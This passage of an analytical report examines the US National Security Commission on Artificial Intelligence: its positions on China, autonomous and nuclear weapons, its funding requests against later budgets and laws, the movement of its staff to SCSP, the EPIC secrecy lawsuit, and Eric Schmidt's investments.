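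The commission wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chips and to have several domestic sources of advanced chip manufacturing. Keeping that lead meant using export controls to slow China as well as speeding up America. The commissioners asked for the United States and its allies to jointly control exports of chip-making equipment, and for investors from competitor nations to disclose more. They chose hardware partly because algorithms are hard to stop at a border. The Portulans Institute's finding that China lags in the controlled fields is consistent with the controls working, but governments tend to restrict what a rival already struggles to make, so the lag alone does not show that the controls caused it.

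Besides help with export controls, the commissioners wanted allies to join an Emerging Technology Coalition of democracies that would defend technical standards, finance digital infrastructure and resist authoritarian uses of AI. They also wanted a Multilateral AI Research Institute to strengthen the United States as a centre for joint research.

### Where the commission wanted to work with China

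The commissioners did not want to cut all ties with China. The South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial intelligence competition from China* centred its account of the final report on this point, quoting the warning that dramatic steps could be costly for Americans. In the draft, the commissioners explained that such steps would deprive universities and companies of scarce talent, efficient supply chains, customers and capital. They proposed "targeted disentanglement", separating the two countries only in sectors that mattered to security.

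The commissioners also proposed a regular, high-level dialogue with China on science and technology. Its two stated aims were to find joint projects on problems such as climate change and disaster relief, and to let each government raise concerns about particular uses of AI. In their letter, Schmidt and Work drew a similar line between discovering vaccines, where the country should "race together with partners", and the strategic competition with China, which it had to win. Neither the letter nor the dialogue's stated aims mention joint work on keeping advanced AI under human control, though in chapter 4 the commissioners did propose talks with China about the safety of military AI.

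### Conditions for using autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are usually defined as weapons that select and strike targets without human intervention, according to Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons Increases Risks*. The commissioners had postponed judgment on them in 2019. They said then that they were "not glorifying the prospect of AI-enabled warfare", but thought the United States had to examine AI "through a military lens" because its rivals were doing so (Breaking Defense, 2019).

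*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, chapter 4 of NSCAI's final report, concludes that armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully if the weapons are properly designed and tested and a human commander or operator authorises their use. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, and forbid attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military gain. The commissioners considered weighing harm against gain a moral judgment and left it to a human commander. They also wanted people to remain accountable for the results.

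But the commissioners did not want to require human approval for every step of an attack. They thought this was unrealistic and might push commanders towards less precise, unguided weapons that kill more civilians. In their view, once a person authorises an attack on a target or group of targets, the weapon may complete the attack itself. How often it should stop for fresh approval depends on how predictable it is, how great the threat is and how much time there is. A weapon that spends a long time in a city, where conditions change, may need approval more often than one underwater.

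Suppose the launcher detector from the earlier example guided an armed drone, and a commander authorised the drone to destroy the missile launchers in one area. Even in clear weather, the detector raised 495 false alerts for every 95 correct ones. If the drone fired at each alert, most of its targets would not be launchers, even though a human had authorised the attack. Authorisation protects civilians only if the person giving it knows the weapon's error rates and can set limits that reflect them.

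The commissioners relied on existing procedures to ensure that American weapons would meet these conditions. A 2012 Pentagon directive, number 3000.09, requires senior officials to approve a lethal autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding, and requires new tests when its operating state changes. Lawyers also review every new weapon. The commissioners judged these procedures "capable of ensuring" safe, reliable and lawful use. Yet chapter 7 describes traditional testing as inadequate and calls for an entirely new type. The two chapters are consistent only if "capable" is a prediction that the department could adapt its procedures in time. The Pentagon's later decision to halve its independent testing office has made that look less likely.

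*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that the military certify AI systems before it awards contracts, using a standard document that records the tests, training data, suitable uses and known ways of failing. It argues that brittleness and opacity are design faults that operators can do little about once a weapon is in service. The commissioners also wanted safeguards in the design, but they did not make certification a condition of buying.

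### The case against a treaty

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a United Nations convention on conventional arms. The commissioners opposed a global ban for three reasons. Governments had not agreed on a definition, and a broad one might cover weapons the United States already used. Nobody could verify compliance, because inspectors would need access to weapons' software at short notice and no country would want to reveal it. Finally, Russia and China would probably make empty promises, so a treaty would mainly restrain countries that obey international law. If allies joined and the United States did not, their forces would also find it harder to fight together.

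The third reason rests partly on a separate judgment that there was "little evidence" of equally rigorous procedures in rival countries. The commissioners cited Russia's use of poorly performing ground robots in Syria and China's export of armed drones, including the Blowfish A3, whose maker advertised autonomous lethal strikes. Neither country had published a counterpart to the Pentagon's directive. Secrecy is a reason for suspicion but weak evidence of what a country does in private, and the commissioners acknowledged that such procedures might exist in secret.

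They kept all four judgments from the January draft, but changed much of the wording around them.

| Subject | Draft, January 2021 | Final text, March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| A global ban | "not in the interest" of US or international security | "not currently in the interest" |
| Which systems bring benefits | "well-designed" ones | "properly designed, tested, and utilized" ones |
| AI that recognises targets | "can reduce" mistaken identification | has "the potential to reduce" it |
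| China | Has "developed autonomous weapon systems" and is exporting them | Is pursuing more autonomy and exporting drones with "autonomous functionalities" |
| Research on verification | For future "AI arms control agreements" | For future agreements on AI-enabled weapons |

Most of the changes made the text more careful. The word "currently" leaves room for a later commission to support a treaty, and the added words on testing bring chapter 4 closer to chapter 7. The last change narrows the scope, since "AI arms control" could have included agreements on AI that is not part of a weapon. The commissioners also removed a sentence warning that AI-enabled weapons might not account for proportionality or threats to civilians.

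Critics thought that danger deserved more attention. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a treaty. The Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* contrasts the commission's position with the common view among human rights and arms control groups that fully autonomous weapons cannot be trusted to obey the laws of war. Just Security's article attributes this distrust to the fact that the user of such a weapon does not choose a specific target. It adds that the failures and unforeseen interactions that the commissioners feared might escalate a war also make the weapon unpredictable for civilians nearby.

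The commissioners' best reply was that people also make terrible mistakes. They cited a study that blamed mistaken identification for about half the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties in Afghanistan. More accurate recognition could save many lives, but this supports a machine that advises a soldier at least as well as one that fires by itself. A better argument for autonomy is that some weapons, such as defenses against incoming missiles, must react faster than people can. That argument applies to fewer weapons, so some of the others could still be banned. The commissioners themselves left open the regulation of specific types if countries could verify compliance.

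### Nuclear launch and accidental war

The commission took a firmer line on nuclear weapons. It asked the United States to state publicly that only humans may authorise a nuclear launch, and to press Russia and China for the same promise. If the two countries refused, Washington should mount an international campaign to condemn them. AI could still help detect an attack and rule out false alarms. Public reports indicated that Russia had once installed a "dead hand" system to automate launch authorisation, and Chinese participants in unofficial talks had hesitated to make such a commitment.

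Nobody could verify this promise either. The commissioners thought it was worth having because it might ease a "classic prisoner's dilemma." They reasoned that countries that trust others not to automate have less reason to automate themselves. That describes an assurance game, not a prisoner's dilemma. The table gives invented scores for one country, where higher numbers are better.

| That country's choice | Rival keeps humans in charge | Rival automates |
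|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in charge | 3 | 0 |
| Automate, in a prisoner's dilemma | 4 | 1 |
| Automate, in an assurance game | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, a country scores higher by automating whether its rival keeps humans in charge (4 against 3) or automates too (1 against 0), so an unverifiable promise changes nothing. In an assurance game, a country does best by matching its rival. If *p* is the chance that the rival keeps humans in charge, doing the same scores 3*p* on average and automating scores 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so keeping humans in charge is better when *p* is above one half. A promise that nobody can check can still help by raising *p*.

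This reasoning weakens the case against a weapons treaty. The commissioners rejected a ban partly because countries could not verify it and Russia and China would not commit to it sincerely, but they accepted both drawbacks in a nuclear pledge. The difference may be that the pledge would not change US policy, which already left the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, whereas a ban would take away weapons the United States wanted. The consequences of failure are also far worse with nuclear weapons. Still, the commissioners set a higher standard of proof for safety measures that required giving up a military advantage.

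The nuclear proposal made progress. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop, and in November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The commissioners feared that in a conventional war, automated systems would misread each other and fight faster than leaders could negotiate. They proposed that American officials discuss this with Russia in an existing security dialogue and set up a similar one with China, which had resisted the idea for nearly a decade but had recently shown interest. The three countries could write rules for encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the American and Soviet navies. They could also build in "automated escalation tripwires", which would block automatic escalation in agreed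 situations unless a human intervened. The commissioners cited a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) for the idea of an incidents agreement. At a panel that CNAS (2021) held in the week of the report's release, Scharre noted that the commission had devoted a whole chapter to the risks of these weapons.

The remaining proposals were longer-term. The United States would agree on standards with its allies for developing and testing the weapons. Its defence and energy departments would look for ways to verify future agreements, such as tamper-proof records that inspectors could spot-check. They would also study ways to stop unauthorised people from using or reprogramming a weapon, and might share these with Russia and China. The United States had set a precedent in the 1970s, when it shared with the Soviet Union the technology for locks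 that prevent unauthorised people from arming a nuclear weapon. In this passage the commissioners used "loss of control" mainly to mean weapons in the wrong hands, and the locks they had in mind would not restrain a system that pursued its own ends. They also doubted that there was any safety device for AI that would not make a rival's weapon work better.

### Whether talk of a race makes one

A broader objection is to the language of the whole report. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, researchers at Cambridge, argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if no race exists, because it discourages careful discussion and may start a real race in which developers neglect safety. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* similarly criticised the commission's report for reinforcing a belief,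 already common among senior officials in both parties, in a long struggle with China for global supremacy.

The assurance game shows how this could happen. If American officials hear that China's promises are empty, their estimate of *p* falls, and restraint looks worse to them. Chinese officials who read that America must win may conclude the same about Washington. Each government then speeds up, which confirms the other's fears.

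The commissioners could reply that they did not start the competition. China had announced its aim to lead the world in AI four years before their report, and ignoring that aim would not have made it go away. They also asked for talks, testing and limits alongside the call to win. This is a good answer to the charge that they invented a race, but it does not address the worry that competition could make countries less cautious. In chapter 4 they predicted that dependence on AI in battle could push countries to field untested systems and leave less time for human oversight. They discussed this pressure mainly as a reason to distrust Russia and China. The United States would feel it too, and they relied on American procedures and ethics to withstand it.

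It is hard to measure how much one report added to the pressure, because other bodies were using the same language. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another congressional commission, urged Congress in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Chan (2026) presented *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* as testimony at a House hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". NSCAI's commissioners had proposed nothing as extreme as a crash programme for AGI, but they had already described AI as a competition that the country had to win, even when they thought more general AI was decades away.

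## The money requested and the laws that followed

The commissioners attached dollar amounts to many of their proposals and drafted legislation to carry them out. Comparing those requests with later budgets and laws shows the priorities of the commission and the government it advised more clearly than the report's wording does.

### What the commission asked for

The largest request was for civilian research. In its *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to the final report, NSCAI asked for $2 billion for non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2022, doubling every year to reach $32 billion in 2026, for a five-year total of $62 billion. The government had spent about $1 billion in 2020, according to NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation* (2021), the action plan for chapter 11. The target seems to be based more on a comparison than on the cost of particular projects. SCSP (2024) called it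 a "strategic spending goal" that mirrors what the government spends on biomedical research.

The best-known figure is $40 billion, which Schmidt and Work called "a modest down payment on future breakthroughs". The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law (2021) explained that this is a yearly rate rather than a one-off total. The commission wanted to reach it within five years, covering defence and civilian research together. It combines the $32 billion with $8 billion a year for AI research at the Pentagon. If Congress had paid the $8 billion every year from 2022, as the funding table proposes, the two programmes would have cost $102 billion by the end of 2026.

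The commissioners requested $34 billion for chips over several years. Of this, $15 billion was for grants to build factories, at about $3 billion per project, and the rest was for research, packaging and a national technology centre. Schmidt also recommended a 40% refundable tax credit for building chip factories, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The funding table excludes the credit, so $34 billion understates what the chip programme would have cost the Treasury.

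Other large requests were a one-time $8.2 billion for the new education act, $1 billion a year for intelligence technology until 2032, and a National Technology Foundation whose budget would grow to $20 billion a year. The foundation would have spent part of the $32 billion for AI research, so the two sums overlap. The table also mixes yearly sums with multi-year totals, so adding up its lines would give a meaningless number. The commissioners called every figure an initial estimate.

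### The share for testing and safety

Four lines in the table pay for testing, standards or oversight of whether AI systems work properly.

| Request | Sum per year |
|---|---|
| AI test beds at NIST | $25.0 million |
| Responsible-AI leads and their staff in national security agencies | $21.5 million |
| A team to coordinate government work on AI standards | $3.3 million |
| Independent centres to test systems that could affect US persons | $1.2 million |
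| **Total** | **$51.0 million** |

The commission asked for $2 billion for civilian AI research and $8 billion for defence AI research in 2022, the first year. The four budget lines total $51 million, or 0.51% of that $10 billion. If they stayed at $51 million while research funding grew to $40 billion in 2026, their share would fall to 0.13%.

These percentages are a minimum, because some of the research money would also have gone to testing. Three of the commissioners' 11 priority areas for civilian research concern reliability: TEVV, robustness against attack, and ways to assess risk. If agencies had divided the $32 billion equally among the 11 areas, those three would have received $8.7 billion, more than a fifth of the $40 billion. The agencies could also have given them almost nothing, because the commissioners set exact amounts for research prizes, institutes and data programmes but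 not for testing research.

The table also has no line for the new Pentagon testing methods and ranges that the commissioners recommended in chapter 7. That chapter's only line pays for one lead official and two assistants per agency. The omission is partly defensible, since the Pentagon could pay for tests out of each weapon's budget. It is harder to explain why the commissioners requested only $1.2 million for independent test centres, which need skilled staff, when they requested $2.5 million to encourage a culture of "Thinking Red", which means planning from the enemy's point of view.

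Defence against misuse would have received more money than reliability. Five funding lines for countering foreign disinformation, detecting faked media and improving cyber defence total between $126.5 million and $146.5 million. No line funds research on loss of control. The closest item is in the TEVV priority, which includes better methods to "explore, predict, and control" the behaviour of AI systems so that they do not interact in harmful ways. The same list of priorities includes work "toward more general AI", without requiring progress on control first.

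### Counting the recommendations

The second measure, a count of recommendations, classifies each of the final report's 16 chapters by the aim its proposals mainly serve, based on NSCAI's one-line summaries. "Rights" means legal protection for people affected by AI systems, and "competitiveness" includes faster adoption of AI by the armed forces. Chapters that have no single main aim, or that mainly aim to counter misuse, count as "mixed". Each line of the funding table has the same code as its chapter.

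| Main aim | Chapters | Number of chapters | Lines in the funding table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 to 14, 16 | 11 | 31 |
| Mixed | 1 (threats), 4 (autonomous weapons), 15 (international order) | 3 | 30 |
| Reliability | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Rights | 8 | 1 | 1 |

Some lines could be classified differently. The independent test centres count as rights because they are in chapter 8, but they would test systems. The standards team counts as mixed because it is in chapter 15. Shared standards make it easier to judge whether a system is reliable, but they also help the companies of whichever country writes them. If both lines moved to reliability, along with the NIST test beds from chapter 1, reliability would have four lines out of 63.

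Competitiveness dominates the count under any reasonable coding, but the count is a poor measure of how much each proposal mattered. The $32 billion for research is one line, and so is a $1 million programme of science envoys. Chapter 15 has 24 lines, many of them small diplomatic programmes. Four chapters have no funding lines, including the one on autonomous weapons. A rule requiring continuous testing of every defence system might change the armed forces more than a dozen funded programmes would, but it would not appear in the table.

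Sources disagree on the total number of recommendations. The Journal of Robotics, Artificial Intelligence & Law gave more than 100, over 50 of them relevant to the House Armed Services Committee. GovCIO Media's *NSCAI Report* gave "more than 60", which may refer to the 63 lines of the funding table. According to CAIDP's *US Commission Sidesteps American Values in Recommendations on AI*, the commissioners voted on about 80 in October 2020, before the final report.

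### The defence acts for 2021 and 2022

Congress passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021 over President Trump's veto on 1 January 2021, two months before the commission finished its final report, so any influence the commission had on the act came from its 2020 reports. ExecutiveGov (2021) reported that, by the commission's closing tally, the act included "over 19" of its recommendations. Tara Rigler, the commission's former spokesperson, put the number at 19 in The Batch's *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021).

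Rigler's examples include assessing recruits' skill in computational thinking, training human resources staff to develop AI talent, and funding civilian AI research. The act also made the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center report directly to the department's leadership, a change MeriTalk listed among the commission's recommendations.

The act included the National AI Initiative Act, which set up a White House office to coordinate federal AI research and gave the AI research institutes a legal basis. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the law authorised $868 million for the National Science Foundation (NSF) in the first year, rising to $1.06 billion in 2025. AIP also reported that the law's description of the institutes includes work on "ethical, societal, safety, and security implications". Authorisations set out what Congress may spend, but the money comes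 from separate appropriations, which can be much lower.

After the final report, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2021) told two House subcommittees in *Joint Written Testimony* that the commission would spend its remaining months on implementation. Elise Stefanik, the lawmaker behind the commission's creation, promised to put many of the final recommendations into the defence act for 2022. That act, which President Biden signed in December 2021, required the Pentagon to set performance objectives and measures for AI readiness. Schmidt and colleagues had asked for such goals in their testimony.

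The Batch also repeated a claim from Wired that the commission's recommendations had entered "over 190 laws" in 2021 alone. This cannot be literally true, since Congress did not enact that many laws in total that year. The number may refer to bills or individual provisions.

### Chips, science and later law

In August 2022 the CHIPS and Science Act provided $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing and $11 billion for research, along with a 25% tax credit for chip factories. The grants were more than twice what the commission had requested, but the tax credit was smaller than it had requested. The law also authorised large increases in science budgets, but SCSP found two years later that Congress had not funded many of them, including the increase for the Department of Energy's advanced computing programme.

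The table compares the main proposals with what happened to them.

| Aim | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competitiveness | $15 billion in grants for chip factories | $39 billion in 2022 |
| Competitiveness | $32 billion a year for civilian AI research by 2026 | About $3 billion a year up to 2025 |
| Competitiveness | A National Technology Foundation | A technology directorate inside the existing NSF |
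| Competitiveness | A Digital Service Academy and a Technology Competitiveness Council | Neither is in the defence acts for 2021 and 2022 or the CHIPS and Science Act |
| Reliability | Standards and measures from NIST | A voluntary risk framework, which Congress ordered in the 2021 defence act and NIST published in 2023 |
| Reliability | Agencies apply the commission's guide to responsible AI | A law of December 2022 told the White House budget office to consider the guide when advising agencies |
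| Reliability | Responsible-AI leads in security agencies | In 2024 the White House told agencies to appoint chief AI officers, who both promote AI and manage its risks |
| Rights | Independent test centres | No counterpart in the same three acts |

Congress paid generously for chip factories but turned down most of the commission's other expensive proposals. The testing proposals did fairly well by comparison, though mostly as guidance that agencies could interpret for themselves. The proposal to put outsiders in charge of tests made the least progress. The Pentagon later weakened testing by halving its independent testing office, which did not require repealing any of the commission's work.

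### What the commission can take credit for

A provision that resembles one of the commission's recommendations may have had other origins. The commission's claim to have influenced a provision is strongest where it published draft text first and nobody else was promoting the same idea. It attached legislative language to its first set of recommendations in March 2020 and to its *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* that October. In testimony that year, NSCAI said that both the House and Senate versions of the defence bill included its proposals. One speaker in the House debate credited Schmidt and Work by name but called their commission a "defense policy board" (Congressional Record, 2020).

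The narrow personnel measures are the most likely to have come from the commission. Few other groups were asking the Pentagon to assess recruits' computational thinking, and such a provision seems unlikely to have passed without a sponsor who had read the commission's reports.

The larger laws had support independent of the commission. The National AI Initiative Act began as a House science committee bill in March 2020. Members of both parties introduced the chip incentives as a separate bill that June, and Congress authorised them in the 2021 defence act, before the commission's final report came out. A bill from May 2020 had already proposed a technology directorate at the NSF. The commission had recommended action on AI hardware in March 2020, before the chip bill was introduced, and its warning about reliance on a single overseas plant may have won some votes. But a worldwide chip shortage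 and the prospect of new factories at home gave members of Congress reasons to vote for the subsidies regardless of the commission's advice.

The CHIPS and Science Act is the most expensive law on the commission's list, but it probably would have passed without the commission. The commission's influence is easier to see in small legal provisions, including a 2022 one that cites its guide to responsible AI. This difference in influence matters for judging how the commission weighed safety.

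### The claim that 20% were carried out

By one estimate, the government had carried out about 20% of the commission's recommendations by December 2024. The estimate comes without a list of the recommendations counted as carried out or the total used, and both are needed to check it.

The 19% figure may come from dividing the 19 recommendations in the 2021 defence act by the roughly 100 in the final report. If so, it is a poor measure, because the 19 came from the reports of 2020 and the 100 from a later list. It would also leave out everything the government did after January 2021, including the chip subsidies. Dividing by a total of 80 would give 24%, and dividing by 63 would give 30%.

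Partly adopted recommendations are also hard to count. The NSF's technology directorate does some of what the commission wanted from a National Technology Foundation, but with far less money and no independence, so readers could count it as either a success or a rejection. The 20% estimate is therefore too weak to show whether the government listened to the commission.

For comparison, commissions that Congress did not create in response to a disaster have had about 31% of their recommendations adopted in full, according to FDD (2020), a Washington think tank. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2021), a similar body on cyber security, reported that the same 2021 defence act included 25 of its 52 recommendations that required legislation. It had an advantage in timing because it published its main report in March 2020, a year before the AI commission finished.

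### Research spending against the target

The research target is easier to check because the government publishes yearly figures through NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research. NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard* lists a request of $1.5 billion for non-defence AI research for 2021. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) combines civilian and defence research for recent years, so the defence spending has to be subtracted. In 2025, for example, agencies spent an estimated $4.19 billion, including $0.85 billion by the Pentagon, which leaves $3.34 billion for non-defence research.

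| Fiscal year | Commission's target | Non-defence AI research | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4 billion | $3.2 billion | 80% |
| 2024 | $8 billion | $3.1 billion | 39% |
| 2025 | $16 billion | $3.3 billion (estimate) | 21% |
| 2026 | $32 billion | $2.2 billion (President's request) | 7% |

Spending roughly doubled between the 2021 request and 2023, when it was fairly close to the target. It then stayed almost flat while the target kept doubling. SCSP compared the $3 billion spent in 2024 with the $32 billion target for 2026, which made the shortfall look larger than it was at the time. The 2026 spending figure is a request, and NITRD notes that actual spending tends to be higher, but no plausible increase would close a gap of almost $30 billion.

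Funding for the AI research institutes also fell short. The commission wanted an extra $200 million a year for them from 2022 to 2024, but their entire budget was $118.5 million in 2023 and $69 million in 2024, according to NITRD.

NIST, the agency the commission relied on most for standards and measurement, fared better than most in the 2026 request. Its AI research funding would fall from about $56 million in 2025 to $54 million in 2026, while funding for civilian AI research as a whole would fall by about a third. The NIST figures include AI work other than testing.

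CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* reports that private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, but argues that public money is still needed for work that brings companies little short-term return, such as interpretability, cyber security and privacy. The United States kept its lead in AI while the government spent a fifth of what the commission had asked for, which suggests that the lead depended less on federal research than the commissioners had feared. If CSIS is right about companies' incentives, the shortfall may have hurt safety research more than competitiveness.

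### Was the military "AI-ready" by 2025?

NSCAI divided its 2025 readiness goal for the Pentagon into two parts. The first was to build the foundations: shared digital infrastructure, a workforce that understands the technology, and faster purchasing, budgeting and oversight. The second was to reorganise, develop new ways of fighting, set performance goals and design a network joining the services. Both parts list reforms without specifying a level of performance that would count as ready.

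The Pentagon made some of the changes. In 2022 it merged the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a new office for data and AI, and by then Congress had ordered the Pentagon to set the readiness measures. But the National Academies committee found that the Air Force was still adopting AI slowly in 2023. The commissioners had called the shortage of technical talent the greatest obstacle to readiness, but the defence acts for 2021 and 2022 did not include the academy they proposed as a remedy. In January 2026, after the deadline, the Defense Secretary was still setting targets for faster adoption.

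The goal was therefore at most partly met. It also reflects the commissioners' priorities, since they set a deadline for adopting AI but none for the Pentagon to have the new testing methods they thought it needed to use AI safely.

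## Staff careers, funding and conflicts of interest

The commission answered to Congress, which shaped what happened to its advice, while SCSP answered to the founder who funded it. Staff lists, court records and financial disclosures show how much the two bodies had in common and give reason to ask whose interests the advice served.

### Who moved to SCSP

NSCAI listed 44 staff in its final report. SCSP's *Generative AI*, published in September 2023, lists 47 on its third page, not counting research assistants. Seventeen people appear on both lists, making up 39% of the commission's staff and 36% of SCSP's. Two of the commission's former interns and one of its outside contributors had also joined SCSP, bringing the total to 20. This count omits anyone who moved to SCSP in 2021 and left before September 2023, so the true number is probably higher.

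| Group at the commission | Staff | Also at SCSP in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Executive and legislative | 7 | 7 |
| Operations and legal | 6 | 4 |
| Research and analysis | 29 | 6 |
| Senior advisers | 2 | 0 |
| **Total** | **44** | **17** |

The commission's managers moved to SCSP together, while most of its analysts went elsewhere. Ylli Bajraktari went from executive director of the commission to chief executive of SCSP. His chief of staff, Michael Gable, and his director of operations, Angela Ponmakha, made up the rest of SCSP's executive team. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, became an adviser to SCSP, as did Mac Thornberry, the former congressman who had nominated Schmidt to the commission. Andrew Moore, another commissioner, co-chaired SCSP's task force on generative AI with the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. SCSP credited the two men with bringing in some of the main developers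 of frontier models.

The people who had worked on testing and ethics are a better guide to safety than the overall count. Three staff members wrote the 2021 edition of the commission's technical guide with Eric Horvitz. One of them, Rama Elluru, moved to SCSP and led its work on governance and intellectual property. The other two, Jessica Young and Charles Howell, are not on the 2023 list. SCSP's *Who We Are* lists three of the four commissioners in the ethics group, Horvitz, Mignon Clyburn and José-Marie Griffiths, as current or former expert advisers.

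SCSP's leaders therefore knew the commission's arguments about reliability, so if they later gave testing less attention, they did so knowingly. But the overlap can't show that they still agreed with those arguments, or that they had agreed in 2021. Staff drafted the final report, but 15 commissioners from different backgrounds decided what it would recommend. Many of the same people worked at SCSP without those commissioners, and the technology had changed a great deal by then.

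*The Bridge Builder* (Northrop 2022) described the commission's intended remit as wider than China. In SCSP's 2023 report, Schmidt and Bajraktari called competition SCSP's "organizing principle" and rivalry with China the defining feature of world politics.

### Careers in government, research and business

Several people who had worked for the commission, or contributed to its report, moved into posts that dealt with AI policy.

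| Person | Role at the commission | Later post | Work on AI risk in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Commissioner | White House, March 2021; president of RAND, July 2022 | Misuse of AI in biology; theft of frontier models |
| Seth Center | Senior adviser | Deputy envoy for emerging technology, State Department, January 2023 | International AI governance |
| Michael Horowitz | Outside contributor | Head of a Pentagon office on emerging capabilities, 2022 | Policy on autonomous weapons |
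| Matthew Gentzel | Researcher | Longview Philanthropy, a grant-making adviser | Co-wrote a January 2023 study of AI and propaganda |
| Andrew Moore | Commissioner | Adviser to US Central Command, April 2023 | Co-chaired SCSP's task force |
| Gilman Louie | Commissioner | President's Intelligence Advisory Board, 2022 | None prominent |
| Andy Jassy | Commissioner | Chief executive of Amazon, July 2021 | None prominent, apart from running a company that sells AI |

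Christopher McGuire, one of the commission's researchers, worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden. That job had more to do with the commission's work on competition with China than with its work on testing.

The commission's final report is little evidence of what the individuals who approved it believed, and Matheny is the clearest example. In 2007 he published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. In 2021 he approved the report, which had no chapter on AGI or loss of control. By 2023 he was running RAND, a large research organisation that advises the US government, while its researchers studied whether chatbots could help someone plan a biological attack and how to prevent the theft of frontier models. He was also a trustee of the body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors, until he stepped down that December.

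Center later helped lead the American delegation to talks with Chinese officials about the risks of AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. The commissioners had proposed a regular dialogue with China on technology three years earlier, before ChatGPT changed the politics of AI. Someone familiar with the proposal therefore took part in the talks, but that doesn't show that the proposal led to them.

### The lawsuit over secrecy

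The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the Department of Defense for the commission's records in February 2019 and asked the commission itself that September. It also wanted advance notice of the commission's meetings and permission to attend them. Neither body produced any records, so EPIC sued on 27 September. Its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) named as defendants the commission, the department, and Schmidt and Bajraktari in their official roles. By EPIC's account, the commission had already held at least 13 closed meetings and received more than 100 briefings.

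The first dispute was over the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies. The government argued that the commission was not an agency. McFadden (2019), in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, rejected that argument on 3 December because the act covers any "establishment in the executive branch", and Congress had used almost the same words to create the commission. The judge also pointed out that, in the defence law that created the AI commission, Congress had exempted the Cyberspace Solarium Commission from the act but not the AI commission.

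The government then argued that a body covered by that act could not also fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory bodies to meet in public. On 1 June 2020 the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that both applied. The court also rejected a claim that the commissioners were permanent part-time federal employees, which would have exempted the commission. They were temporary, met irregularly and had other jobs.

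The commission released records in 14 batches between January 2020 and February 2021. EPIC (2021) announced a settlement of its legal fees that July.

Most of what EPIC singled out in the records concerns privacy and surveillance. One email exchange was about a footnote in the 2019 interim report that sharply criticised the European Union's data-protection law. An internal report on China called the consequences of its AI surveillance "draconian" but also described mass surveillance as a "killer application" for AI. In business jargon, a killer application is a use that makes people want a technology, so the phrase may describe the market rather than endorse the practice. An outside presentation recommended AI software for screening job applicants.

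With Schmidt's correspondence, EPIC (2020) also obtained an email about using the defence bill to extend the commission's life, which would allow several months for "socializing our report" with the next administration. Such political planning is ordinary for an advisory body that wants results, and it helps explain why Congress gave the commission another year.

EPIC's summaries of the releases mention no debate about loss of control. That is weak evidence that there was none, because EPIC was mainly looking for threats to privacy. Redactions for internal deliberation and personal privacy also cover much of the correspondence. Those deliberations would be the best evidence of whether anyone proposed a stronger chapter on safety and lost the argument.

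The lawsuit let outsiders watch and comment before the commissioners finished. EPIC used this opportunity to ask for binding legal limits on AI. The commissioners recommended risk assessments and a task force to consider restrictions, but did not draft the limits EPIC wanted. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, a commentary for EPIC, accused them of paying "lip service" to privacy and accountability. That is too harsh, given the commission's detailed proposals on testing and redress, but Winters was right that most of those proposals would not have forbidden any particular use of AI.

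### Schmidt's investments

Schmidt's financial disclosure form ran to 38 pages, far longer than those of the other commissioners, according to Winters. The commission withheld the entire form from EPIC, so the public could not check it for conflicts of interest, although ethics officials could.

CNBC reported in October 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups during the commission's work without disclosing this publicly, and the website Protocol then reported on his venture capital firm. The Office of Senator Warren (2022) summarized both reports in a letter to Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin that December. Schmidt had personally invested in Beacon, a freight company that uses AI in its software. His firm, Innovation Endeavors, had backed Rebellion Defense, which the Air Force selected for contracts worth up to $950 million, and Duality Technologies, which won Pentagon research contracts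 while he chaired the commission. In all, Schmidt and his business partners had put more than $2 billion into AI companies. PYMNTS's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Emerges as Leader on AI Policy* reported that funds he ran or held a stake in had invested in at least 57 companies.

Schmidt's spokesperson told CNBC that Schmidt had followed the disclosure rules. Elizabeth Warren, the Massachusetts senator who wrote the letter, accepted that he had told the government about Beacon but objected that the public had not known. She asked whether he had received any waivers or recused himself from any decisions.

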